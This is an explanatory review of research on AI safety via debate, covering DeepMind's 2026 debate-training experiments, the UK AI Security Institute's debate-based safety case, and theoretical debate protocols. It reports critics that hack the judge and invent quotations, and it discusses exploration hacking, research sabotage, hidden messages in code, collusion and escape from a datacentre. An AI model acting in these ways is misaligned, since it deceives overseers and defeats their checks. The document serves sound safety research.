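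The researchers usually prompted the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end. It behaved the same way when they prompted it to argue against the generator. This follows from the reward, which the critic receives only when the judge votes against the solution. Unlike the debaters in the 2018 proposal, who could choose their answers, this critic always has to argue that the generator is wrong, so when the solution is correct, it can win votes only by misleading the judge.

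Simpler remedies did not work. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to choose the better one led to faster reward hacking, because factors other than correctness influenced its choice. Making the generator split its solution into short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy then dropped quickly. In early tests, using a critic that did not train alongside the generator worked about as well as plain RLAIF or worse. The researchers concluded that the two have to train together, which is also what makes debate resource-intensive.

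They also found that learning to fool a judge may carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. With RLVR, the model scored much higher on the training problems than on the test problems, but the gap was much smaller with an AI judge. Reward hacking also began sooner when they used only a fifth of the training data. Their explanation is that a trick that fools the judge on one question tends to work on any other, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a few training problems on which the judge is easy to fool could do a lot of harm.

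### Weaker judges and dishonest debaters

To test debate with a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdict to fewer than fifty words, which left it little chance of solving the problems by itself. Under plain RLAIF, the generator quickly learned to exploit the weakened judge. Adding a critic slowed this down, and letting the generator reply to the critic slowed it further. With that reply, training with the weakened judge reached almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge without the reply.

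The normal judge gained nothing from the extra turn, much as judges in 2024 gained nothing from extra rounds. The researchers think this is because one critique was already enough to keep its verdicts reliable. If so, the value of a longer debate depends on how much help the judge needs, which is encouraging for a method meant for judges who can't check the work themselves.

The debates themselves were less encouraging. Facing the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, often in bold or capital letters. The generator replied with the same kind of emphasis and attacked the critic. This extra turn helped the judge focus on the mathematics, but the players had not learned to argue honestly. The experiment did not include human judges, who would have to ignore a lot of noise in such exchanges.

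In a further test, the researchers prompted the players to be dishonest. They told the generator to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Early in training it did so, sometimes writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. Later it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems normally, and its accuracy rose to a similar peak as without the prompt, presumably because correct solutions won the judge's approval more easily.

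This also happened without a critic, so the reward for convincing the judge can override the prompt even without debate. As before, accuracy peaked higher with a critic, and the judge's verdicts remained more reliable. The critic's behaviour was harder to correct. When told to steer the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict, it kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge continued to believe it. The generator still reached about the same peak accuracy.

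The researchers acknowledge that following a dishonest prompt is a mild form of misalignment. The model had no lasting goal of its own to protect, and it lost nothing by dropping the instruction. The researchers did not test models that have learned to misbehave, leaving that for later work. Until someone runs those tests, the result provides little evidence about a model that deliberately behaves well in training to avoid having its goals changed.

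### What the word limits hide

Debate did not work until the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In their first attempts, critiques grew longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because length swayed the judge too easily. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers think "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of training with debate unless something constrains the players.

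A word limit is consistent with the 2018 game, which also had short turns, but it is a crude fix. A critic may be able to expose an algebra mistake in 100 words, while a subtle flaw in a long research paper could take several pages to explain. The limit may therefore do the most harm on the work where people most need debate. The researchers would like a judge that can handle longer arguments, or rules that restrain the critic without limiting how much it can write.

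Other groups' results suggest that success depends on such details. In a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Gould and colleagues found that optimising the critic added little. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's group used easier problems, most of which its model could solve before training. This may explain the difference in results, but nobody has yet tested it by changing only the problems' difficulty.

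The researchers also tested whether the critic would do better with an incentive to be accurate. They kept the generator fixed and rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly at this, but it learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for that alone. So it could often tell whether a solution was correct but struggled to convince the judge. The judge may be too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too unlikely to change its verdict. Either way, weak judging was still a problem two years after the group first identified it.

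The choice of mathematics also probably makes debate look better than it would on the work it is meant for. The researchers chose it because they could check every answer and see exactly when the judge was being fooled. But a problem with one right answer also gives the judge a definite standard to check arguments against. A persuasive bad argument may be much harder to recognise when a question depends on values or has no agreed answer.

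The experiment may have made debate harder in another respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A generator can make a mistake and still arrive at the right number, so even when the critic has found a real error, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to reach the right verdict. Debate is appealing largely because it is supposed to spare the judge that work. The method might be better suited to tasks in which one serious error is enough to decide the verdict.

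### What the training experiment cost the group

The two papers give some idea of how much Google DeepMind has put into debate. In 2024 the researchers prompted models, which takes many queries but does not change the models. In 2026 they updated all the weights of a Gemini model, using the company's own training algorithm and collection of problems. The main comparison took eight training runs, and the tests with weaker judges, dishonest prompts, less data and alternative methods added more. A company would probably not allow this much use of its training systems for a project it considered a formality. The group also took the step it had announced two years earlier.

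Each paper has eleven authors, and Kenton, Noah Siegel, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Rohin Shah worked on both. The group has therefore kept several experienced debate researchers and brought in new people. Eleven is a large number relative to the size of the wider safety team, though some authors may have contributed only briefly or may belong to other parts of the company.

The investment was also limited in scale. The model was small and from an older generation, since Shah and Farquhar had already mentioned a risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro in July 2026. The researchers do not report using debate to train any model that Google has released. They also describe difficulties for anyone who tries to do so. They had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems, so it needed more steps to reach its peak. Sharing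 one model between the two roles may make them interfere with each other, while using separate models would double the memory required.

Kenton and colleagues call the results an encouraging early step and say they plan to continue. They want to extend debate to tasks that a program can't grade. In this experiment, they detected reward hacking using an answer key, which they would have to replace with expensive human evaluation or some other substitute for those tasks.

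## The UK AI Security Institute's safety case based on debate

In May 2025 the Alignment Team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made debate its first research subject. The team published a detailed argument setting out what a developer would have to show before claiming that debate had made an AI system safe, and it pointed out several gaps in that argument. A year later, two of the four people who wrote it were leaving for a new organisation in which debate is one of several approaches, and the team's members were writing mostly about broader problems.

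### How the team came to debate

Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, left Google DeepMind for UK AISI in December 2023 and officially started in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalls that about 80% of his early technical advice concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The Institute set up a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived and later split it into several teams.

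Researchers had already sketched safety cases for two easier situations, in which the developer argues either that a model isn't capable of serious harm or that safeguards would contain it even if it tried to cause such harm. Both arguments rely mainly on testing the model. If a system is too capable for either argument, its developer has to show that it won't try to do serious harm even though it could. Benjamin Hilton, Jacob Pfau, Marie Buhl and Irving wrote the first detailed sketch of such a case, which gave them the basis for the team's research agenda.

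In that agenda, UK AISI explains that the team began with honesty because many of the ways a misaligned system could cause large-scale harm involve deceiving someone, and because people could ask an honest system whether a plan is dangerous. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general, and debate already aims at something close to it. The team wanted to support its claims with "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training method will produce the intended behaviour given enough time, data and computing power. It thought tests on current models might be too weak by themselves and a full mathematical proof of safety might be out of reach.

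The team writes a safety case for a promising technique, finds where evidence is missing, and turns each gap into a problem that an outside specialist could solve. For example, a complexity theorist could improve a debate protocol without working on how to choose good judges. The team estimated that existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment. For people who study human judgement, UK AISI suggests testing whether training improves when raters' more confident ratings are given more weight. The Institute also funds such work through the Alignment Project, a £27 million grant programme, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

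Debate was the first technique to go through this process. Hilton wrote in *UK AISI Alignment Team* (2025), his introduction to a series of six posts, that the "initial focus" was on training honest systems through scalable oversight. The series includes the agenda, the safety case and a post on prover-estimator debate that Irving wrote with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind.

### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

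Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own research. They focus on the risk that the agent could sabotage this research by faking data, running misleading experiments or leaving a bug in its code. If the research concerned safety, the company might then trust a dangerous system.

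The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days to answer, such as how a program that operates a computer should store its working context. The agent might run for 12 hours, using the datacentre as it likes, and send back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. Another copy of the model, the "oracle", discusses research ideas with staff but can't run code. The oracle would need a separate safety case, because it could try to manipulate or blackmail the people it talks to.

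Before staff use a paper, a version of the model trained to check papers debates it several times. They use the paper only if it passes every time. To argue that this arrangement is safe, the developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers in nearly all cases.
3. Its error rate stays low while it is in use.
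4. The remaining errors are too few and too minor to add up to a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues define an honest agent as one that gives correct answers. This is stricter than the ordinary meaning, which allows a person to be honest but mistaken. The agenda therefore includes a search for a formal definition that is closer to the ordinary one and might make honesty easier to guarantee.

### Whether the agent has learned to play

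Training is supposed to bring the two debaters to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy. To show that this has happened, the developer would need a proof that good strategies exist for debaters with realistic computing power, and evidence that further training brings little improvement. Training could still have settled on mediocre strategies when much better ones exist. Buhl and colleagues give only weak evidence against this. They cite a result about simple games in which every option fits in a table, and they note that debate isn't such a game.

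Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. A debater might know a strong counterargument but never use it, to keep humans from learning about it. Its improvement would then level off, just as it would if the debater had run out of good moves. They call their view that this is the main danger "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank.

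The safety case therefore needs exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. Developers could train a separate model to predict how much a debater would gain by exploring further. They could also have a trusted model make many attempts at an argument and keep the best, which gives a minimum for what the debater ought to find. A third option is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training her opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will also need new methods that look inside the model. They don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee from any of these methods.

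They still prefer this problem to the more familiar one of detecting scheming, which is hard to define. A developer with an exploration guarantee wouldn't have to identify the model's hidden goals, only check whether it is getting about as much reward as it could. But this helps only if the reward is sound, since a model that thoroughly explores a flawed reward may get better at reward hacking.

### Whether good play means correct answers

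Because the developer can't check most of the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure called M. M would write out every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about the end of every branch. It would take far too long to run, but they think it would probably give true answers. The developer has to show that a debate, which follows only one branch, gives nearly the same results as M, and that M is usually right even when its inputs change slightly.

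Obfuscated arguments could make debate's answers differ from M's, because M would find a hidden flaw that real debaters might miss. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to make these arguments a losing strategy. But this protocol needs M to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of sub-claims don't change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that research questions are usually stable. The protocol gives no answer to unstable questions, which is safe but not very helpful if most questions are unstable.

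M could also be wrong. A good researcher's sense that an experiment is worth running may come from years of experience, and a debater might not be able to defend it step by step. A dishonest debater could use a word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch wouldn't notice. Older protocols with cross-examination can catch this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate can't. Buhl and colleagues hope that somebody will combine the two.

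Judges' random mistakes should average out over many debates, but a bias that always favours the same kind of bad argument will not. Trial debates in mathematics could show how often judges are right, though judges may do worse on questions without a known answer. Because the judge in training is a model imitating people, the developer must also show that it imitates them accurately and isn't colluding with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

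### Why the case covers only low-stakes errors

Even a well-trained agent may behave differently once deployed, either because it meets unfamiliar problems or because it was only pretending to be honest during training. The proposed remedy is online training, where training continues while the agent is in use. The developer uses debate to evaluate every answer and action, and updates the model at regular intervals. If the agent starts to behave worse, the updates should correct this.

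But online training corrects mistakes only after they happen. It is therefore suited to what Paul Christiano called low-stakes settings, where a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Buhl and colleagues give a bound on the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the delay before retraining, T is the number of decisions, and ε′ is the share of cases that debate training still gets wrong. The O means that the loss grows no faster than this expression, apart from a constant factor. Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision:

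ρk/√T + ρε′

The first part shrinks as the agent makes more decisions and training corrects it. The second part stays the same however long training continues, so the loss is acceptable only if the error rate is tiny or each mistake does little harm. If one decision could let the agent escape, a low average would give little assurance of safety. According to the agenda, an advanced model might be able to choose when its errors occur, and could make them when they would do the most harm.

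The fourth claim therefore depends on whether the agent takes enough bad actions in a run to carry out effective sabotage. As an invented example, if the agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% of them are bad, it takes about ten bad actions. If effective sabotage requires a hundred, the agent is very unlikely to manage it, but if it requires five, the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as a skilled saboteur could make it do. This is cautious, but it makes the estimate of how many actions sabotage requires very important, and that number could fall as online training makes the agent more capable.

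Resetting the datacentre stops errors from accumulating over many runs, but the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike. The sketch also lists malicious code and escape from the datacentre as dangers but doesn't develop the arguments against them.

For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest applying debate to possible actions before the agent carries one out, but they are far from confident that this would be enough. They conclude that even the low-stakes argument isn't strong with current techniques, though better techniques could make it much stronger.

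### Biased judges and hidden choices

Two further posts in the series deal with gaps in the case. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that human judges are right on most questions but wrong on some unknown fraction ε. Debate then needs a way to avoid conclusions that depend on those errors.

In the protocol that UK AISI describes, Alice has to defend an argument whose conclusion holds no matter where the errors fall. For example, if judges answer 1,000 equally weighted questions for M and ε is 1%, up to ten answers could be wrong, and nobody knows which. If changing some set of ten answers would reverse the conclusion, Alice shouldn't win, and the system should report that it is uncertain. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when a sufficiently robust argument exists.

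This improves the safety case because the developer no longer has to assume that human errors are random, but it also limits which questions debate can answer. An argument with a hundred essential steps would fail if one judgement was wrong, while an argument with several independent lines of support could survive. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on alignment proposals, asked how anyone would choose ε, since many important questions have no known answers to compare with the judges' verdicts. Setting ε too low gives false confidence, and setting it too high makes the system refuse to answer most questions.

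In a forum comment, Irving calls systematic bias "a big issue" and gives an example close to the safety case. Many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work, so judges may be too generous towards the research results that could do the most harm if wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight.

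The other post, *Unexploitable search* by Pfau and Irving, concerns answers that are correct but still harmful. A huge number of different programs can satisfy the same request. A misaligned model could pick one that works but makes a later attack easier, or hide a message in the variable names. A debate about whether the program is correct would not reveal either problem.

Pfau and Irving want a way to make the model choose among valid solutions with the right kind of randomness, so that it can't use the choice to pursue its own goals. The agenda proposes testing several training methods that reward variety, on tasks that contain a hidden harmful objective. A method that worked would help with a weakness in the fourth claim, which is that a series of harmless-looking choices can add up to sabotage even if none of them counts as an error. The agenda lists both the theory and the experiments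 as open problems.

### Objections to the sketch

A commenter on the forum version of UK AISI's sketch argued that obtaining exploration guarantees would require solving most of the alignment problem. In the worst case, the commenter said, the developer would have to get the model to output any information it has that humans could check, including a secret password it would almost never produce by chance. The commenter also doubted that a developer could tell when training was finished, since more training would probably always make the debaters slightly better.

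The team doesn't claim to have an answer. But one member, replying to a comment on the agenda, found it encouraging that exploration hacking might be a larger part of the problem than he had thought, because it might be tractable. The two sides seem to agree on where the difficulty lies. The critic also thought developers could handle some cases at some levels of capability, so the disagreement is mainly about worst-case guarantees. The sketch assumes an only slightly superhuman system and may not need a guarantee that strong, although nobody has yet shown that a weaker one would be enough.

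Another commenter expected the debaters to compete at manipulating the judge, or to cooperate to persuade someone to let them out. One of the authors agreed that the low-stakes part of the case was its weakest and that the sketch included too little about the agent undermining its own safeguards. The author was unsure about manipulation but thought that debates which break claims into parts would favour honesty, because a debater can lose on a single inconsistency and can't hide it among other claims. Google DeepMind's debate training, published in 2026, gives the worry some support, since the critic invented quotations when it faced a weakened judge. But that experiment didn't split arguments into sub-claims, so it didn't test the author's answer.

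Charlie Steiner asked why debate is needed where human judgement is already good. The authors replied that evaluating a criticism is easier than thinking of it, and that a person may be able to judge one small sub-claim even if the whole question is too difficult. This is a good reason to expect some benefit from debate, but it doesn't settle how often a difficult research question breaks down into parts that people can judge.

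Dai's main objection was that debate could raise questions unlike any the judges had considered. People deal with such questions through philosophy, which is slow, and they can be hard to talk out of a bad idea once they accept it. He doubted that formal theories would help, because promising ones have often turned out to be flawed.

Irving answered that an imperfect theory can still be useful if people know its limits. Physicists noticed where Newton's theory failed long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Similarly, debaters might be able to show that current human theories can't settle a question, even if they couldn't teach the judges a better theory. Irving conceded that this would prevent people from using some of what the AI system knows. That might be tolerable for a careful company working alone, but much less so if its competitors used AI systems without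 the same restriction.

### Departures and the team's work since

Irving's role at UK AISI changed well before he left. By the end he was Chief Scientist, and about 20% of his technical advice was on alignment. He left in 2026 to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and planned to continue advising the Institute.

In June 2026 Irving and others launched a non-profit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. It lists Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from the Alignment Team among its founders and says more of the team's researchers are joining, but it doesn't name Hilton or Buhl. Its grant of up to $160 million, described in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, lets it offer more computing power and higher pay than most non-profits. The Alignment Team probably lost much of its expertise in debate through these departures, since Irving and Pfau wrote or co-wrote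 nearly everything in the 2025 series.

Debate has a smaller place in the new organisation than in the team's first agenda. Resolution presents it as one method within scalable oversight, alongside learning theory, game theory and other areas. The founders point out that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria, so they hope learning theory can fill this gap in the safety case. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that no single bet within alignment is "all that likely to work."

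In a mid-2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." A year earlier, he and his co-authors had been optimistic that prover-estimator debate would avoid the problem. He wasn't recommending a rival method, because he said other forms of scalable oversight would face the same difficulty. He also said that current models become less accurate after a few turns of debate, whereas people can debate for hours. Experiments on today's models may therefore reveal little about debates between superhuman systems.

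The team's later work raises doubts about the sketch's intended use. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety research without intending to deceive. Much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, and copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots.

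*Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies no good way to combine related pieces of evidence, and adds that debate may therefore not work for such tasks. Five studies by copies of the same agent might look like five independent confirmations when all of them depend on one faulty measurement. Resetting the datacentre wouldn't help, because the copies can make the same mistake without coordinating. This is consistent with the 2025 agenda, which already warned that an AI researcher could be honest and still wrong. But it means a successful debate safety case would solve less of the problem of automated research than its setting suggests.

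Other recent work is further from debate. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Buhl and Irving, discusses how the speed, scale and opacity of AI systems make them hard for people to supervise. Irving's forum posts also include a study of lie detectors for AI models, a different approach to honesty. None of this shows that the team has abandoned debate, and its earlier list of open problems still includes an invitation for outsiders to work on it. But given the departures and the newer papers, the team probably no longer organises its work around debate as it did in May 2025.

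Debate was never the main priority of the Institute as a whole. When asked what UK AISI should do in the coming years, Irving spoke about testing models for dangerous capabilities, strengthening companies' safeguards and advising on policy. The Institute's research on AI control has also been closer to practical use than its work on debate. When the control research began, no developer had control safeguards in place, so researchers built simulated ones and attacked them. By 2026, according to Irving, OpenAI and Anthropic had both deployed monitors of this kind. He described the Alignment Team's strategy as a bet on "field building", which fits its practice of handing problems to outside specialists. Universities and other organisations may therefore do much of the debate research the team wanted, with the Institute supplying questions and grants.

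## The theorists who design debate protocols

A small group of theorists designs the rules of debate and tries to prove that honest debaters win under them. In 2023 the group consisted of three people at Google DeepMind. It now includes computer scientists at several universities, three of whom found and fixed a mistake in the group's work. The theorists can deal with obfuscated arguments, but only when a conclusion doesn't depend on every detail being right. In October 2026 four of them proved that no protocol can do much better unless it models human judgement differently.

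### Who they are

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras all worked at DeepMind when they wrote *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Irving then moved to UK AISI, but the three kept working together. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed their next protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A July 2026 revision adds three authors who had found a mistake in the main theorem: Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin.

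Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) with colleagues including Simon Marshall of UK AISI and two university theorists, Ilan Newman in Haifa and Mario Szegedy at Rutgers. Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen wrote the October 2026 paper without Irving or Piliouras.

Brown-Cohen is the only person who worked on all four papers. He also took part in both of DeepMind's large debate experiments, so the link between the theory and the company's practical work depends heavily on him. Irving is now at Resolution, which hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

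Other groups have joined in, partly as critics. They include cryptographers at MIT, learning theorists in Canada and researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Xun has support from an institute funded by the US National Science Foundation, an Australian government department funded the CSIRO project, and Li has a philanthropic grant. The longer author lists show that more people are interested, but they are weak evidence of lasting commitment, since a complexity theorist may join a paper for one problem and then return to other work.

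### Checking one disputed step

The theorists treat human judgement as a black box, which they call an oracle. The debaters and the judge can ask how a person would answer a question, but they can't inspect how the person decides. This means the theorists can't use many famous results about how a weak computer can check a much stronger one, because those proofs require the exact code of the computation. The 2018 theorem about two opposing debaters still holds with a black box, and this is a large part of why debate appeals to theorists.

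A good protocol is complete and sound. Completeness means that when Alice's claim is true, she can win by being honest, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that when her claim is false, an honest Bob can win, whatever Alice does.

In doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out a whole argument, the other disputes a step, and a person checks only that step. The debaters use what they already know about people to predict how a rater would judge each step, so the number of questions put to people stays the same whether the argument fills ten pages or a thousand.

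People don't always give the same answer, so a second version has Alice state the probability of each step's outcome. If Bob objects to one of these probabilities, the judge estimates it by asking people repeatedly. The number of questions is still fixed, but it can be huge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with 192d² log 100 questions, where d is at least 150 if a small shift in people's answers can change the result by an equal amount. With d = 150, that is about 20 million questions about a single step. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than necessary, and nobody would run the protocol this way, but the theorem by itself doesn't show that the amount of human effort would be practical.

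The bigger limitation is that Alice has to write everything out. A programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The original debate protocol avoided this by following a single branch of a huge argument. Doubly-efficient debate gives up that advantage to guarantee that the honest side can win with limited computing power.

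### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* deals with a narrower question, which is how many bits of a debate the judge must read to decide it correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this number the debate query complexity. For a question that a circuit of s logic gates can answer, they prove that it is at most

log₂ s + 3

Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit with s gates. Bob then names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three bits from Alice's list, which give that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

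They also show that a judge who reads this little can still settle every problem that debate can settle with an efficient judge. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a constant number of bits. If the answer depends on every part of the question, the judge needs to read at least this logarithmic amount.

This is encouraging because human attention is debate's scarcest resource. However, the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments. The number of bits read is also a poor measure of human effort. A person can compare three bits at a glance, but might need a week to decide whether one step in a scientific argument is sound.

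### Estimating where the mistake is

Prover-estimator debate is meant to recover the efficiency of following one branch. Bob only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, whereas in earlier protocols of this kind he had to find the false one, which an obfuscated argument makes impossible.

Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and says which. She splits that sub-claim in turn, and the debate continues until a person can judge what is left.

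In most rounds, Alice earns her reward by catching Bob in an inconsistency. For example, if Bob gives a claim a probability of 30%, Alice says that is too low, and his estimates for the claim's parts imply 70%, she gains in proportion to the 40-point difference. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with a person's verdict. The possible reward increases with every round, so if Bob lies for most of the debate and Alice catches him near the end, her gain outweighs her earlier losses.

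Now suppose Alice uses an obfuscated argument with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 points. If she does this again in the next round, his error falls to about one point. Alice can't gain much, because she doesn't know which sub-claim is false either.

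This defence makes honest arguments harder too, since Bob can attack any argument by slightly lowering the probability of many sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that if each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. If Alice can't find a stable argument, the judge rejects her claim even if it is true.

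Their first preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one sub-claim is true given what is known about others. The main theorem was wrong under that definition, so the corrected version uses each sub-claim's overall probability. UK AISI's 2025 safety case relied on this protocol about a year before the correction. The correction left the basic idea intact, but the error is a reason to be careful about building a safety argument on a recent proof that few outsiders have checked.

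Even the corrected theorem has practical limits. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in a round. With ten sub-claims, this factor is already over a billion, so each round can have only a few sub-claims. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a debater trained this way could still answer a small share of them wrongly.

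Another limitation is that the theorem doesn't show whether ordinary training would find Bob's strategy. It describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Here Alice goes first, and Bob has a good reply to any strategy she might use. But his reply depends on hers, possibly in a complicated way, and the proof constructs it with an algorithm that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers.

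### Why it is enough to check a few papers

Li and colleagues remove several of these limitations with a simpler protocol. They return to the AI agent that carries out a social science project. Alice claims that a statistical assumption in her paper is justified, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them, or two-thirds, meet both conditions.

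If she is lying, at most 49 papers really support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob doesn't have to know which ones. He picks one of the 66 at random, and his chance of choosing a bad one is at least 17/66, or slightly more than 1/4. Alice then has to defend her claim about that paper by splitting it into smaller claims, and so on. The full protocol works like this:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must support the claim under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote.
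2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the sub-claims. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.
4. After d levels, a person judges the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

The measure in step 2 is fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives every sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that any set of mistakes large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight for which this is possible:

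ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ over every such set is at least 1

In the example, it takes 17 mistakes among the 66 papers to reverse the majority, so Bob can give each paper a weight of 1/17. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, which gives him at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one.

At each level he again has at least a 1/4 chance of following a false sub-claim, so his chance of catching the lie over d levels is at least 1/4ᵈ. The work needed to find it grows as 4ᵈ, compared with 99ᵈ for checking every branch. For d = 3, these values are 64 and 970,299.

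A lying Alice could still win 63 debates out of 64, so the debaters have to repeat the process. Catching her with 99% probability would take 293 debates, each ending in one human judgement. In general, Li and colleagues repeat the debate a number of times proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, which makes the chance of missing a lie very small on long questions. If Alice's reward in training depended on a single debate, honesty would increase her chance of winning by as little as 1.6 percentage points.

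If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, one bad paper would reverse the result. Bob might have to check all 50, so the protocol lets him reject the argument as too sensitive. An argument that needs all 99 sub-claims to be true is even more sensitive. Many mathematical proofs have this form, though software can sometimes check them directly. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors had already suggested using such software for mathematical claims and debate for claims that depend on human judgement. The solution is much less clear for a long chain of reasoning in law or engineering, where every step matters but no program can check it.

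Both protocols cover the same class of stable arguments, but the new guarantee is stronger in two ways. It applies to every question, so Alice can't hide a few lies by being right most of the time. And when Alice has a suitable argument, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Bob no longer has to adapt to Alice's way of lying. He measures the sensitivity of her argument and picks at random, without needing to know whether any sub-claim is true. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they haven't trained any models to test it.

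### Why better rules won't reduce the cost

Li and colleagues also prove that, for these arguments, no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. The limit applies even to a checker who can see Alice's whole argument and has an honest Bob to help, but can consult only m human judgements. If the argument has sensitivity ρ at each of its d levels, there is always a set of judgements that would reverse the conclusion if changed. The checker is unlikely to consult that set, so changing it alters the verdict with a probability of at most m/ρᵈ.

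With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a checker must consult at least 63 judgements to be right 99% of the time. This count includes judgements Bob predicts himself, so he can't get around the limit by relying on his own knowledge of people. Their protocol therefore uses nearly as few judgements as possible, apart from the repetition factor.

This settles much of what the group set out to learn within its usual framework. To handle more sensitive arguments, theorists would have to drop the black-box assumption, for instance by finding some regular structure in human judgements. Inspecting the code of a computation makes classical proofs much more powerful, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could inspect human judgement this way. In practice, it remains unclear how many real disputes have stable arguments, and counting votes among published papers is an unusually favourable case.

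### Doing without the opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether debate needs two debaters. They object that it may be unrealistic to require models of equal ability, one of which has an incentive to be truthful. Instead, they have a single untrusted AI system prove its answer to the judge.

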